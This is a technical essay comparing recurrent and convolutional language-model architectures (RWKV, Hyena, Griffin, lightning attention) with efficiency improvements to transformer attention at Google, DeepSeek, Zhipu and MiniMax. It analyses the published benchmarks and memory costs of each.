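RWKV joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023 and is now a non-profit open-source project under it. Volunteers and academics write much of the research, and sponsors have supplied the computing power. RWKV's *Eagle & Finch* (2024) acknowledges that Stability AI paid for most of the training behind versions 5 and 6. Peng co-founded a company in Shenzhen to commercialise the models. In mid-2024 it had seed funding and a team of 30, 40% of them part-timers and interns. The company's chief operating officer told Shenzhen Daily that version 7 might reach a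 trillion parameters. The largest version 7 model listed in BlinkDL's *rwkv7-g1* in May 2026 had 13.3 billion.

| Version | Largest model | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 (2022–23) | 14 billion | 0.33 trillion |
| RWKV-5 (2023–24) | 7 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| RWKV-6 (2024) | 14 billion | about 2.5 trillion |
| RWKV-7 World (2025) | 2.9 billion | 5.6 trillion, of which 2.5 trillion under version 6 |
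| RWKV-7 G series (2025–26) | 13.3 billion | 10 trillion for the 2.9-billion model |

### From a running average to an editable memory

The token-mixing step in RWKV-4 is simple. For each channel, the layer computes

wkvₜ = (Σᵢ e^(−(t−1−i)w + kᵢ) vᵢ + e^(u+kₜ) vₜ) / (Σᵢ e^(−(t−1−i)w + kᵢ) + e^(u+kₜ)),

where i runs over all earlier tokens. This is a weighted average of past values. A token's weight depends on its own key and on its age. The decay w is fixed after training, and u gives the current token a separate weight. The layer then multiplies the average by a number between 0 and 1, the receptance, which it computes from the current token and the one before. There is no query. A later token can turn the whole average up or down, but it cannot pick out one earlier token.

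In *RWKV*, Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023) trained six RWKV models on the Pile. On twelve language tasks, the models performed about as well as the transformers Pythia, OPT and BLOOM at similar training compute. That was a real achievement for a recurrent network in 2023, although Pythia is a weak baseline, as the Mamba comparisons showed. The team also trained 45 models of various sizes and found that loss fell with compute along the same kind of curve as a transformer's. Earlier researchers had reported that LSTMs do not scale this way.

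RWKV-4's state held only five numbers per channel in each layer. RWKV-5 replaced the running averages with a 64-by-64 table of numbers for each head, which raised the total to 66 numbers per channel. The state of a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 channels and 32 layers therefore grew from 655,360 numbers to 8.7 million. RWKV-6 then made the decay rates vary with each token.

RWKV-7 can also edit what it has stored. The layer first blends each token's vector with the previous token's. From these blends it computes a value v, a key k, a receptance r (which now acts as a query), a decay w and a correction strength a. The last two have a separate entry for every key dimension. The layer then makes two keys out of k. The removal key κ is k times a set of learned factors, rescaled to length one. The writing key k̃ is k times 1 − α(1 − a), where α is also learned. The update is

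Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁diag(wₜ) − (Sₜ₋₁κₜ)(aₜ⊙κₜ)ᵀ + vₜk̃ₜᵀ.

The first term decays the state, the second subtracts some or all of what the state returns for the removal key, and the third writes the new value. The layer computes its output by multiplying Sₜ by r, normalising the result, adding a bonus for the current token and applying a gate.

### What RWKV-7 can compute in theory

Peng and colleagues prove that a single RWKV-7 layer can track five cups through any number of two-cup swaps and tell whether they all end up in their original places. If the widely believed complexity-theory conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ holds, transformers with a fixed number of layers can't do this, and neither can models with a fixed number of recurrent layers that only apply a separate decay to each entry of their state, such as Mamba.

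The subtraction term makes this possible. Take a state with two entries, (5, 2), no decay, and the removal key (1, −1)/√2. If the layer subtracts twice what it reads under that key, the entries swap and the state becomes (2, 5). The actual layer can subtract at most the amount it reads, so the proof also halves the decay factor w. Each swap then halves the state, and the normalisation step afterwards removes the effect of this scaling.

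The released models can only approximate the swap. For stable training, they keep every entry of w above 0.545, but the proof requires 0.5.

The paper's main theorem is the broader claim that four RWKV-7 layers can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. The construction cuts the text into blocks. The first three layers look up how each block changes the machine's state, and the fourth applies those changes one simple step at a time. The lookup table can grow exponentially with the number of machine states. With 5 states and an alphabet of 10 symbols, it needs on the order of 10¹⁰ entries, so we can't infer from the theorem what a trained model of ordinary size will learn.

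Small experiments support the theory. On tasks that require multiplying a long chain of group elements, which generalise the cup problem, RWKV-7 tracked state better than transformers, S4 and Mamba, but slightly worse than classical recurrent networks.

### The 2025 comparison with transformers

Peng and colleagues compared their models with open transformers of similar size. The English average covers nine tests, including MMLU, and the multilingual average covers six.

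| Model | Training tokens | English average | MMLU | Multilingual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7, 2.9B | 5.6 trillion | 71.5% | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 trillion | 71.4% | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15 trillion | 67.8% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| RWKV-6, 3B | 2.5 trillion | 62.9% | 28.3% | 57.9% |

RWKV-7 matched Qwen2.5's English average with less than a third of the training tokens, which looks like a large saving in compute. But the tie hides a deficit of almost 11 points on MMLU, which a lead of about 1.5 points on the other eight tests cancels. (Llama's token count is hard to interpret, because Meta made that model by shrinking a larger one.)

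None of these transformers was trained on RWKV's data, so the table compares whole training programmes rather than architectures alone. RWKV's corpus was built to cover many languages, which alone could explain the multilingual lead. It also includes FLAN, an instruction collection that draws on the training sets of several of these English tests, though the transformers may have been trained on similar material.

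A fairer test used text from after January 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. It measured how far each model could compress the text, with a lower percentage meaning better prediction. The averages were close, at 7.57% for Llama 3.2 3B, 7.66% for Qwen2.5-3B and 7.74% for RWKV-7. RWKV-7 was the best of the three on fiction and clearly the worst on program code (5.16% on Python, against 4.15% for both transformers), differences that probably owe a lot to the training data.

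Recall improved over earlier versions but was still limited. In a test that hides a phrase in repeated filler text, the 2.9-billion-parameter model found the phrase perfectly in texts of up to 35,000 tokens, but its accuracy declined on longer ones. In the test with many key-value pairs, a tiny RWKV-7 with a state of 8,192 numbers recalled 73% of 256 pairs. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about 0.55 bits per number, far less than a 16-bit number could hold. Making the state four times larger raised the score to 99%.

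The RWKV project has kept releasing models. In its own evaluations, a 13.3-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model scored 76.5% on MMLU and a 7.2-billion-parameter one scored 65.1%. If the test settings are comparable, the smaller model only matches Qwen2.5-3B's score in the 2025 table, despite having more than twice as many parameters. The project released a newer 7.2-billion-parameter model in August 2026, trained on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. The training data for the recent models is harder to assess than that for earlier ones. The European Open Source AI Index's *RWKV* (2026) notes that the model card lists some datasets without explaining how the developers used them.

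### Why low adoption is hard to interpret

RWKV has never been compared with a transformer in a matched training run at the scale of a leading model. Peng and colleagues had at most 96 NVIDIA H800 chips, and they continued from old checkpoints because they lacked the resources to train from scratch. By the 6ND rule, training their largest model took about 10²³ operations, and training Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens took about 80 times as many. Even if RWKV had performed as well as the transformer at every size, a project with these resources would have had trouble producing a model that many people wanted to use.

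RWKV's small number of users doesn't show that the architecture is inferior, but money may not have been the only problem. The RWKV project says the design makes the model weak at tasks that require looking back through the text, and matched tests of Mamba-2, a related architecture, found the same weakness. RWKV is also sensitive to how a prompt is laid out, which makes it awkward to use in software written for transformers.

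Some of the obstacles were practical. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load open models, supports RWKV-7 natively only from version 5.15, which had not been released when the August 2026 model came out. The model card also warns about speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. A recurrent model mixes the draft into its state, so the software must keep copies of earlier states to restore if the draft is rejected, whereas a transformer can just delete the draft's keys and values.

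RWKV has users. Shenzhen Daily reported nearly 400 open-source RWKV projects in 2024 and mentioned China's State Grid as a partner. The largest claimed deployment is much less certain. In September 2024, RWKV announced that its software was on 1.5 billion computers, after people found RWKV.cpp files in the Microsoft Office folder on Windows machines. The project decompiled the files and confirmed their origin, but it did not know why Microsoft had included them. The 1.5 billion figure is an estimate of all Windows 10 and 11 installations, and the presence of the files doesn't mean anyone ran a model.

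A clearer case of someone choosing RWKV for its properties comes from physics. *One More Time* (2026) uses it to represent quantum states, a task in which the model must repeatedly generate spin configurations, one element at a time, during optimisation. RWKV's memory and compute per step stay constant, and the task doesn't require exact recall of a document.

Developers have also reached larger sizes by converting transformers. *RADLADS* (2025) replaced the attention in Qwen2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters with simplified RWKV layers, then trained the converted models to imitate the originals. The 72-billion-parameter version is far larger than any model the RWKV project has trained itself. Recurrent layers can therefore work in a model of that size, but most of this model's knowledge came from the original's training with attention.

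### DNA, speech and small devices

Non-transformer designs did better where long inputs or limited hardware made attention hard to run from the start. Genomics has long inputs. Evo 2, a model of DNA, treats each letter of the genome as a token and processes up to a million tokens at once. At that length, comparing tokens in an attention layer 4,096 numbers wide takes about 61 times as much computation as multiplying by the layer's weight matrices.

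Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, descends from Hyena, a convolutional layer. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reported that Hyena matched GPT-style transformers on ordinary text with 20% less computation. The training runs used at most 15 billion tokens, so the result was weak evidence about large language models.

A Hyena layer turns the token vectors into three streams, named q, k and v as in attention. It multiplies k by v, passes the product through a convolution and multiplies the result by q. The multiplications make the output depend on content, which a plain convolution can't do. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes StripedHyena 2, the architecture behind Evo 2, as alternating three kinds of filter. The short one picks up patterns among neighbouring letters, the medium one covers a longer stretch, and the long one runs as a recurrence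 over the whole sequence. StripedHyena 2 also has a few attention layers, so Evo 2 is a success for a hybrid architecture.

*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that a convolutional multi-hybrid with 40 billion parameters trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimised transformer. Unlike RWKV, this design has had a large training run. Its developers trained Evo 2 at that size on more than 9 trillion tokens. They recommend the design for data made of single bytes or characters, where each token carries little information and sequences get very long.

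Transformers may also be harder to train on DNA. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) compares billion-parameter models of both types, trained on sequences of 8,192 letters. Training repeatedly broke down after about 10,000 steps for the transformers, until the researchers cut the transformers' learning rate to a tenth. This favours the hybrids, but it also means that the final models differ in learning rate as well as architecture.

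The main constraint in speech is delay. A voice assistant has to start talking almost at once and then produce audio at least as fast as it plays, and a few seconds of sound can take hundreds of tokens. Cartesia, a company whose founders include Albert Gu and Karan Goel of the S4 paper, builds speech models on state-space layers. When it launched its Sonic model in 2024, it reported a delay of 135 milliseconds. It also reported half the word errors and four times the throughput of a transformer with the same size and training data. These are the company's own figures. Speech suits a fixed-size state because the next fraction of a second depends mostly on the recent sound and a short script.

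Phones and laptops have limited memory and processor speed. Liquid AI, which makes models for such devices, ran an automated search over possible designs and measured the candidates on the target hardware. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the search selected gated short convolutions with a few attention layers whose heads share keys and values. The resulting models have 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters and handle texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On ordinary processors, they read prompts and generate text up to twice as fast as models of similar size.

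LFM2 doesn't fully support either side of the debate, because it replaces most attention layers with short convolutions and adds no long-range recurrent memory. Each convolution mixes only a few neighbouring tokens, so the model relies on its remaining attention layers to retrieve anything from further back.

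## Google and DeepSeek: making attention cheaper instead of replacing it

The main argument for recurrent models was that attention requires a lot of computing resources on long texts. Google and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek both took this problem seriously but kept attention. Google's choice is more surprising because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had already built a good recurrent alternative and tested it against its own transformers.

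### Griffin and the match with Llama 2

*Griffin* (De, Smith and colleagues, 2024) described two language models built on a new recurrent layer. The first, Hawk, mixes tokens using only that layer. The second, Griffin, follows every two recurrent layers with one layer of sliding-window attention over the last 1,024 tokens. It has no full attention, so its memory stops growing once the window is full.

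Each channel of the recurrent layer keeps a single number h, which the layer updates by

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + √(1 − aₜ²) iₜxₜ, with aₜ = a^(8rₜ).

The gates rₜ and iₜ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token, while a is fixed after training. Suppose a⁸ is 0.95. When rₜ is 1, the layer keeps 95% of the old state and gives the new input a weight of up to 0.31. When rₜ is 0.01, it keeps 99.95% and the new input's weight is at most 0.03. The layer can therefore skip filler tokens and keep almost all of its state. Mamba's gate can also erase the state in one step, but this layer can't unless a is small.

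Griffin's headline result was that it matched Llama 2, Meta's open transformer, after training on about a seventh as many tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2 trillion | 45.3% | 65.3% |
| Google's own transformer, 6B | 0.3 trillion | 38.9% | 64.2% |
| Hawk, 7B | 0.3 trillion | 35.0% | 63.8% |
| Griffin, 7B | 0.3 trillion | 39.3% | 65.8% |

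This is weak evidence for the architecture. Google's transformer, trained on the same small number of tokens, came within 1.1 points of Llama 2, so most of the apparent saving in training tokens came from Google's data and tuning. The new architecture also scored six points below Llama 2 on MMLU, but smaller leads on the other five tests cancel this out in the average.

The comparison with Google's transformer is much stronger evidence, because both models had the same data and tuning budget. Griffin led by 2.8 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 at 3 billion and 1.6 at the largest size, where it also had more parameters. Its loss was lower at every compute budget De and colleagues tried. On the phonebook test, however, Griffin was perfect only when the list fit within its 1,024-token window. The transformer was almost perfect up to its training length and failed beyond it.

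### RecurrentGemma

Google released open-weight Griffin models with 2 and 9 billion parameters under the name RecurrentGemma, alongside its Gemma transformers. According to *RecurrentGemma* (2024), the smaller model averaged 44.6% on 18 tests, compared with 45.0% for Gemma-2B. The larger model averaged 56.1%, compared with 56.9% for Gemma-7B, which has about as many parameters when embeddings are counted. Google trained both RecurrentGemma models on 2 trillion tokens, but trained Gemma-2B on 3 trillion and Gemma-7B on 6 trillion.

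These figures aren't enough to calculate the saving in training compute, although it looks large. Extra tokens bring diminishing returns, and Google did not publish Gemma's scores at 2 trillion tokens. RecurrentGemma also trailed Gemma by almost four points on MMLU at both sizes.

RecurrentGemma-9B generated text up to a hundred times as fast as Gemma-7B. *RecurrentGemma* acknowledges that this was mainly because Gemma-7B stored separate keys and values for every attention head, which transformers don't have to do. Both families processed prompts at about the same speed.

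Most of RecurrentGemma's memory was in its attention layers. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a recurrent layer keeps 4,096 numbers, while a sliding-window attention layer keeps about a million. The attention layer stores one key and one value, shared across heads and 256 numbers each, for each of 2,048 tokens.

### Sliding windows in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google's main Gemma models stayed with attention. Gemma 2 alternated full-attention layers with layers that used a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 used five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer and shortened the window to 1,024 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains this design as a way to reduce the memory that the KV cache needs on long texts. Its description of the architecture does not mention Griffin or explain why Google left out recurrence.

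The Gemma team tested the layout on small models. Changing the ratio of sliding-window to full-attention layers barely affected perplexity, even at seven to one. With full attention in every layer, the cache of a 2-billion-parameter model at 32,000 tokens added 60% to the memory the model itself needed. With three sliding-window layers per full-attention layer and the shorter window, it added less than 15%.

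Recurrence could have saved little more memory than Gemma 3's sliding-window layers already did. At 131,072 tokens, six full-attention layers store a total of 786,432 entries. In the Gemma 3 layout, one full-attention layer stores 131,072 and five sliding-window layers store 1,024 each, for a total of 136,192, or 17% as many. Replacing the five sliding-window layers with recurrent ones that needed no memory at all would have reduced that total by less than 4%. Recurrent layers would therefore have been worth adopting only if they improved quality.

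Gemma 4 keeps the five-to-one layout, except in its smallest model, where the ratio is four to one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also describes how the larger models save memory in their full-attention layers by using each key as the value too. In the 31-billion-parameter model, a key has 512 numbers, and the position encoding changes 128 of them. A layer can store the original 512 and the 128 changed ones, instead of 1,024 numbers for a separate key and value, which cuts the full-attention cache by 37.5%. The description of the architecture again doesn't mention recurrence.

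But even a small change to attention like this one needs support from the serving software before it delivers the saving. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) reports a search of the code of the main serving programs in October and November 2026, months after Google described the method. None of the programs stored the shared numbers only once.

### Savings that came before sparse attention

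Gemma's sliding windows were one of several techniques that had already reduced the cost of attention.

| Technique | Year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 2019 | All heads share one key and one value per token, so with 32 heads the cache is 32 times smaller |
| Sliding-window attention | 2020 | Computation grows linearly with text length, and the cache stops growing at the window size |
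| FlashAttention | 2022 | Same result and same cache, but much less traffic to the GPU's slow memory |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Groups of heads share keys and values, so 32 heads in 8 groups need a quarter of the cache |
| Latent attention | 2024 | The cache holds one compressed vector per token instead of keys and values |

FlashAttention removed a memory bottleneck that operation counts don't measure. At 32,000 tokens, the full table of attention scores for one head has about a billion entries, which take up 2 GB at two bytes each. FlashAttention computes the scores in small blocks in the GPU's fast memory and never stores the whole table. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically with the number of tokens.

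Grouped-query attention became the standard because it is simple. Raschka explains that sharing a single key and value among all heads can noticeably hurt quality, while sharing within groups does less harm. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, can preserve quality better while using the same amount of memory, but it is harder to implement and seems to suit large models best.

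*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, compares latent attention, which stored 576 numbers per token in each layer, with grouped-query attention with eight groups, which stored 2,048. The latent version scored worse until Zhipu changed its optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights in training. Latent attention also does more arithmetic when generating text, because each comparison uses 576 numbers instead of 128.

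### DeepSeek's indexer

Grouped-query and latent attention make the cache smaller, but each new token still has to read all of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced DeepSeek sparse attention, in which a small extra component, the indexer, chooses the earlier tokens worth reading. For the current token t and each earlier token s, it computes the score

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ ReLU(qₜⱼ·kₛ).

Here j runs over the indexer's heads, each with its own query q and weight w computed from the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. In a context of 131,072 tokens, that is one token in 64. Unlike a sliding window, the indexer can select tokens from far back in the text, such as a phone number on the first page.

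The indexer itself still compares each token with all earlier ones, so its compute grows quadratically with context length. Each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers. The KV cache doesn't shrink, since the indexer might select any of the stored entries for a later token.

DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, which used latent attention over the whole text, so it did not have to train a new model from scratch. It first froze everything except the indexer and trained that on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which tokens full attention gave the most weight. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

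In DeepSeek's tests, the experimental release with sparse attention performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on both short and long texts. Both models had the same post-training recipe, and Chatbot Arena voters rated them similarly. On an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, it had also trained on 944 billion more tokens, which may have made up for some loss from attending to fewer tokens.

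### Shrinking the cache in V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek's next models also stored fewer entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes alternating two types of attention layer through the network. A compressed sparse layer merges every 4 tokens into one entry and uses an indexer to select among the merged entries. A heavily compressed layer merges every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Both also read a short window of recent, uncompressed tokens.

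Each merged entry is a weighted average, with weights the model computes from the tokens. An average of 128 tokens loses detail, much as a recurrent state does, so it would be hard to recover an exact phone number from one. But the number of averages grows with the text, and the compressed sparse layers merge fewer tokens into each entry.

At a million tokens, the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its KV cache. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2% of the size that a common form of grouped-query attention would need.

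Any loss of quality is harder to judge. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, but the company also changed the optimiser, the connections between layers and the training data. It did not publish a V4 with full attention for comparison.

V4.1-Flash goes further, with three main changes described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026):

- Several layers share one cache, and some also reuse another layer's selection of tokens.
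- The main cache entries take up about four bits per number.
- The upper 20 of the 40 layers build their long-range caches from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip those layers. This nearly halves the computation for a prompt.

The part of the cache that grows with the text uses 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the V4-Flash figure. Computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

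These figures remove much of the memory advantage that recurrent models once had. In NVIDIA's 2024 comparison, the transformer's cache matched the size of Mamba-2's whole recurrent state after 224 tokens. The cache of V4.1-Flash, a far larger model, reaches that size only after about 132,000 tokens. Part of the difference comes from storing numbers in four bits instead of sixteen, which designers of recurrent models could also try.

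DeepSeek reports that the V4.1-Flash base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, despite having a third of the parameters. The finished model still trails much larger ones on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. As with V4, there is no matched full-attention version to compare it with, so the best evidence on the quality of sparse attention remains the conversion of V3.1-Terminus and a similar conversion at Zhipu.

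More efficient attention also made serving more complicated. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, note that V4's mixture of attention types makes the KV cache much harder to manage.

### GLM-5 compares the alternatives

Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's method for GLM-5 and needed only about 20 billion tokens of further training after the indexer's warm-up. On four tests at 128,000 tokens, the sparse model matched the original on one and beat it on two (86.0% against 79.7% on one set of questions about documents). It scored lower on HotpotQA (63.0% against 66.3%), which requires combining facts from several places.

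Zhipu also tested sliding windows and Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that corrects stored values, on an older 9-billion-parameter model. It replaced half the attention layers and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. The table shows results at 128,000 tokens on RULER, which measures retrieval and related skills, and RepoQA, which involves finding code in a large project.

| Version of the 9B model | RULER | RepoQA |
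|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 75.3% | 65.8% |
| Sliding windows in every other layer | 44.9% | 39.3% |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0% | 58.5% |

Sparse attention did better than any of these. In a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it lowered the RULER score at the same length from 79.2% to 78.9%. *GLM-5* calls the method "lossless by construction", which is an overstatement, because each layer attends to only 2,048 tokens and the HotpotQA score fell.

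The experiment was also a hard test for recurrent layers, because Zhipu had trained the model with full attention and then swapped in layers that work differently. The indexer only has to learn which tokens the existing attention uses. A hybrid trained from the start could give a different result. Training from the start could also matter for sliding windows, which caused a 30-point loss here but barely changed perplexity in Gemma 3's tests, where the models had trained with the windows from the beginning, although perplexity can also hide failures of recall.

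Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, compared the two approaches in models without any full-attention layers. They took transformers that other teams had converted to linear attention, including the RWKV conversions of Qwen2.5. They then ran the original transformers with a window of 64 tokens, in which each token could read the first four tokens of the text and the latest 60. Without any training, the windowed models kept 93.2% of the originals' MMLU scores on average. The best conversion method kept 92.4%. (For one model, QwQ-32B, the windowed scores equal the original's to the decimal on all six tests, so the window may not have been active.)

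A model that can read only 64 tokens has no long-range memory, so its high score shows mainly how little memory such tests require. On school mathematics problems with worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 75.6% to zero with the same 64-token window. A 512-token window raised the score to 41.7%, while the better of two RWKV conversions scored 29.6%. Sliding windows are a low-compute substitute for a poorly converted recurrent model, but neither replaces full attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues did not test hybrids that keep some full-attention layers.

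### Did competition make attention cheaper?

Attention became much more efficient in the same years that recurrent models got good. This fits an old argument, which historians call the sailing-ship effect, that an established technology improves fastest when a rival threatens it. The name comes from the claim that sailing ships improved most once they had to compete with steam. If the same thing happened here, the success of any future challenger will probably make the transformer harder to beat.

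The dates give the argument little support. Multi-query attention, sliding windows, FlashAttention and grouped-query attention all came before Mamba appeared in December 2023. FlashAttention's lead author, Tri Dao, went on to co-create Mamba. Only latent attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention came later. The earlier techniques could have been responses to older efficient designs, such as the linear attention of 2020, but multi-query attention came before that too.

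The developers' stated reasons don't support it either. Google cited the memory that the cache takes up. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says that attention's inefficiency on long sequences was hindering both deployment and post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* cites models that reason at length before answering and agents that work through long tasks. Neither company presented its changes as a response to recurrent models.

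The developers knew about the alternatives. Google had built one, and Zhipu measured Gated DeltaNet before committing to sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists replacing some attention layers with more efficient ones as a way to save memory, but criticizes hybrid designs for still keeping full-attention layers. Technical reports seldom describe rivalries or internal arguments, so competition may have played a part that they don't mention. But the developers had enough reason to act without it, because long reasoning and agent tasks made attention expensive for anyone serving a large model. Either cheaper attention or recurrent layers would reduce that expense.

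By DeepSeek's count, the part of the cache that grows with the text is 437 times smaller per token in V4.1-Flash than in the company's first model, which needed about 389,000 bytes. The constant-size memory of challengers such as Mamba and RWKV is therefore a much smaller advantage over the new model than it was over the old one.

Recurrence remained useful even as attention became more efficient, and Zhipu ended up using both. It first reduced the indexer's computation in GLM-5.2. According to *LongStraw* (2026), only 21 of the model's 78 layers compute a selection of tokens, and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer. According to the model card, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, this reuse cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens.

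Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, later released GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the company describes it as the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* counts 11 layers that combine latent and sparse attention and 34 recurrent layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. Zhipu used recurrent layers for three-quarters of the model even though it had measured a loss of recall from such layers in its GLM-5 experiments.

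## MiniMax: adopting linear attention and then dropping it

MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, started with a recurrent hybrid and went back to attention, whereas Zhipu added recurrent layers after starting with attention. MiniMax has explained its choices more openly than most laboratories.

All the models below are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active per token) | How its layers mix tokens |
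|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | Seven lightning-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion (45.9 billion) | The same |
| M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion (9.8 billion) | Full attention in every layer |
| M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion (23 billion) | Sparse attention, with full attention in some layers |

### How lightning attention works

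Lightning attention is linear attention with software that makes it fast on GPUs. Like the chunked training methods for other recurrent layers, it compares tokens directly only within a block of text and uses the recurrent state for everything earlier. With n tokens, heads of width d and blocks of B tokens, the computation grows as nd² + nBd. If d is 128 and B is 256, each head needs about 49,000 multiplications per token regardless of the text's length, whereas comparing one token directly with a million earlier ones takes 128 million.

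The layer is simpler than Gated DeltaNet. Its decay rates differ between layers but don't depend on the token, and it has no delta rule. MiniMax valued its speed. In tests on 3-billion-parameter models, *MiniMax-01* (2025) found that lightning attention trained at the same speed at every text length. Of the linear designs tested, which included Mamba-2, only lightning attention was faster than an optimised attention implementation.

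MiniMax-Text-01 has 80 layers, of which 70 use lightning attention and 10 use full attention. MiniMax wanted the model to process a million tokens on one machine with eight GPUs and 640 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 456 GB, which leaves 184 GB. The KV cache of the ten full-attention layers needs 41 GB for a million tokens at two bytes per number. With full attention in all 80 layers, it would need 328 GB and wouldn't fit.

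### The evidence that the hybrid was equal

MiniMax trained models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against training compute C for each design:

- softmax attention: L = 3.7087 C^(−0.0798)
- pure lightning attention: L = 3.5391 C^(−0.0768)
- hybrid: L = 3.4797 C^(−0.0763)

The fitted model sizes imply that C is in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 146 petaflop/s-days. With that much compute, the curves give losses of 2.49, 2.41 and 2.38, and the hybrid's savings factor is about 1.8.

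That is a large saving, but the hybrid's curve is flatter, so its advantage shrinks as compute grows. At the compute MiniMax later used for M1's further pretraining, the same formulas give a factor of about 1.45. Even that figure is uncertain because MiniMax used one learning rate for every model size, and its curves have no term for the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

Pure lightning attention also had a lower loss than softmax attention, but it did badly at finding a fact hidden in a long text. *MiniMax-01* concluded that pure linear attention was unsuitable for large language models. The hybrid did better at this retrieval task than both softmax attention and hybrids that used sliding windows in place of lightning attention. At 3 billion parameters, it scored 98.0%, compared with 57.9% for the best sliding-window version.

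*MiniMax-01* attributes the hybrid's lead over softmax attention to memory capacity. Softmax attention can be written as a recurrence with a smaller running state than lightning attention's. But that recurrence restarts from the first token for each new token and rereads the whole KV cache, so the cache is also part of its memory. The explanation is therefore unconvincing, though the measured result doesn't depend on it.

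The largest matched test compared two 28-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, each trained on a trillion tokens. In one of them, MiniMax replaced seven of every eight attention layers with lightning attention. This hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks, including MMLU (49.5% against 49.3%) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems (32.2% against 28.2%). But both models scored under 7% on the harder of two mathematics tests and under 19% on the easier one, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a difference in long chains of reasoning.

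### M1 and the precision fault

MiniMax turned this base model into M1, which reasons at length before it answers. A hybrid suits long reasoning because standard attention needs more computation for each new token as the text grows. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), generating 100,000 tokens took about a quarter of the computation that DeepSeek R1 needed. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and gets rewards for good answers, took three weeks on 512 GPUs, which would have cost about $535,000 to rent.

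M1 did well on long texts. The version with the longer reasoning limit scored 73.4% on a test that requires distinguishing similar items in 128,000 tokens, compared with 51.5% for an updated DeepSeek R1. It scored lower than the updated R1 in competition mathematics (86.0% against 91.4% on the 2024 AIME) and in programming. The two models differ in far more than architecture, but M1 evidently had no general problem with recall.

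Tencent had also built a reasoning model, Hunyuan-T1, that uses Mamba, a recurrent design. *MiniMax-M1* cites it as the exception among competitive reasoning models, nearly all of which relied on traditional attention. Tencent had disclosed few details about the model, so it adds little evidence on how well the approach worked.

M1's reinforcement learning at first failed to raise rewards. In this kind of training, fast inference software generates the answers, and separate training software then recomputes each token's probability. The two probabilities should match exactly. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the other gives 0.50, the training procedure acts as if the model had changed when it hasn't. In M1, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was only about 0.9.

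MiniMax checked the model layer by layer and found that most of the error came from very large values in the output layer, which turns the final vectors into token probabilities. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the rewards started to rise. The fault had not appeared in MiniMax's smaller models with softmax attention, but those models also differed in not being mixtures of experts. Every language model has an output layer, so the fault is weak evidence against lightning attention.

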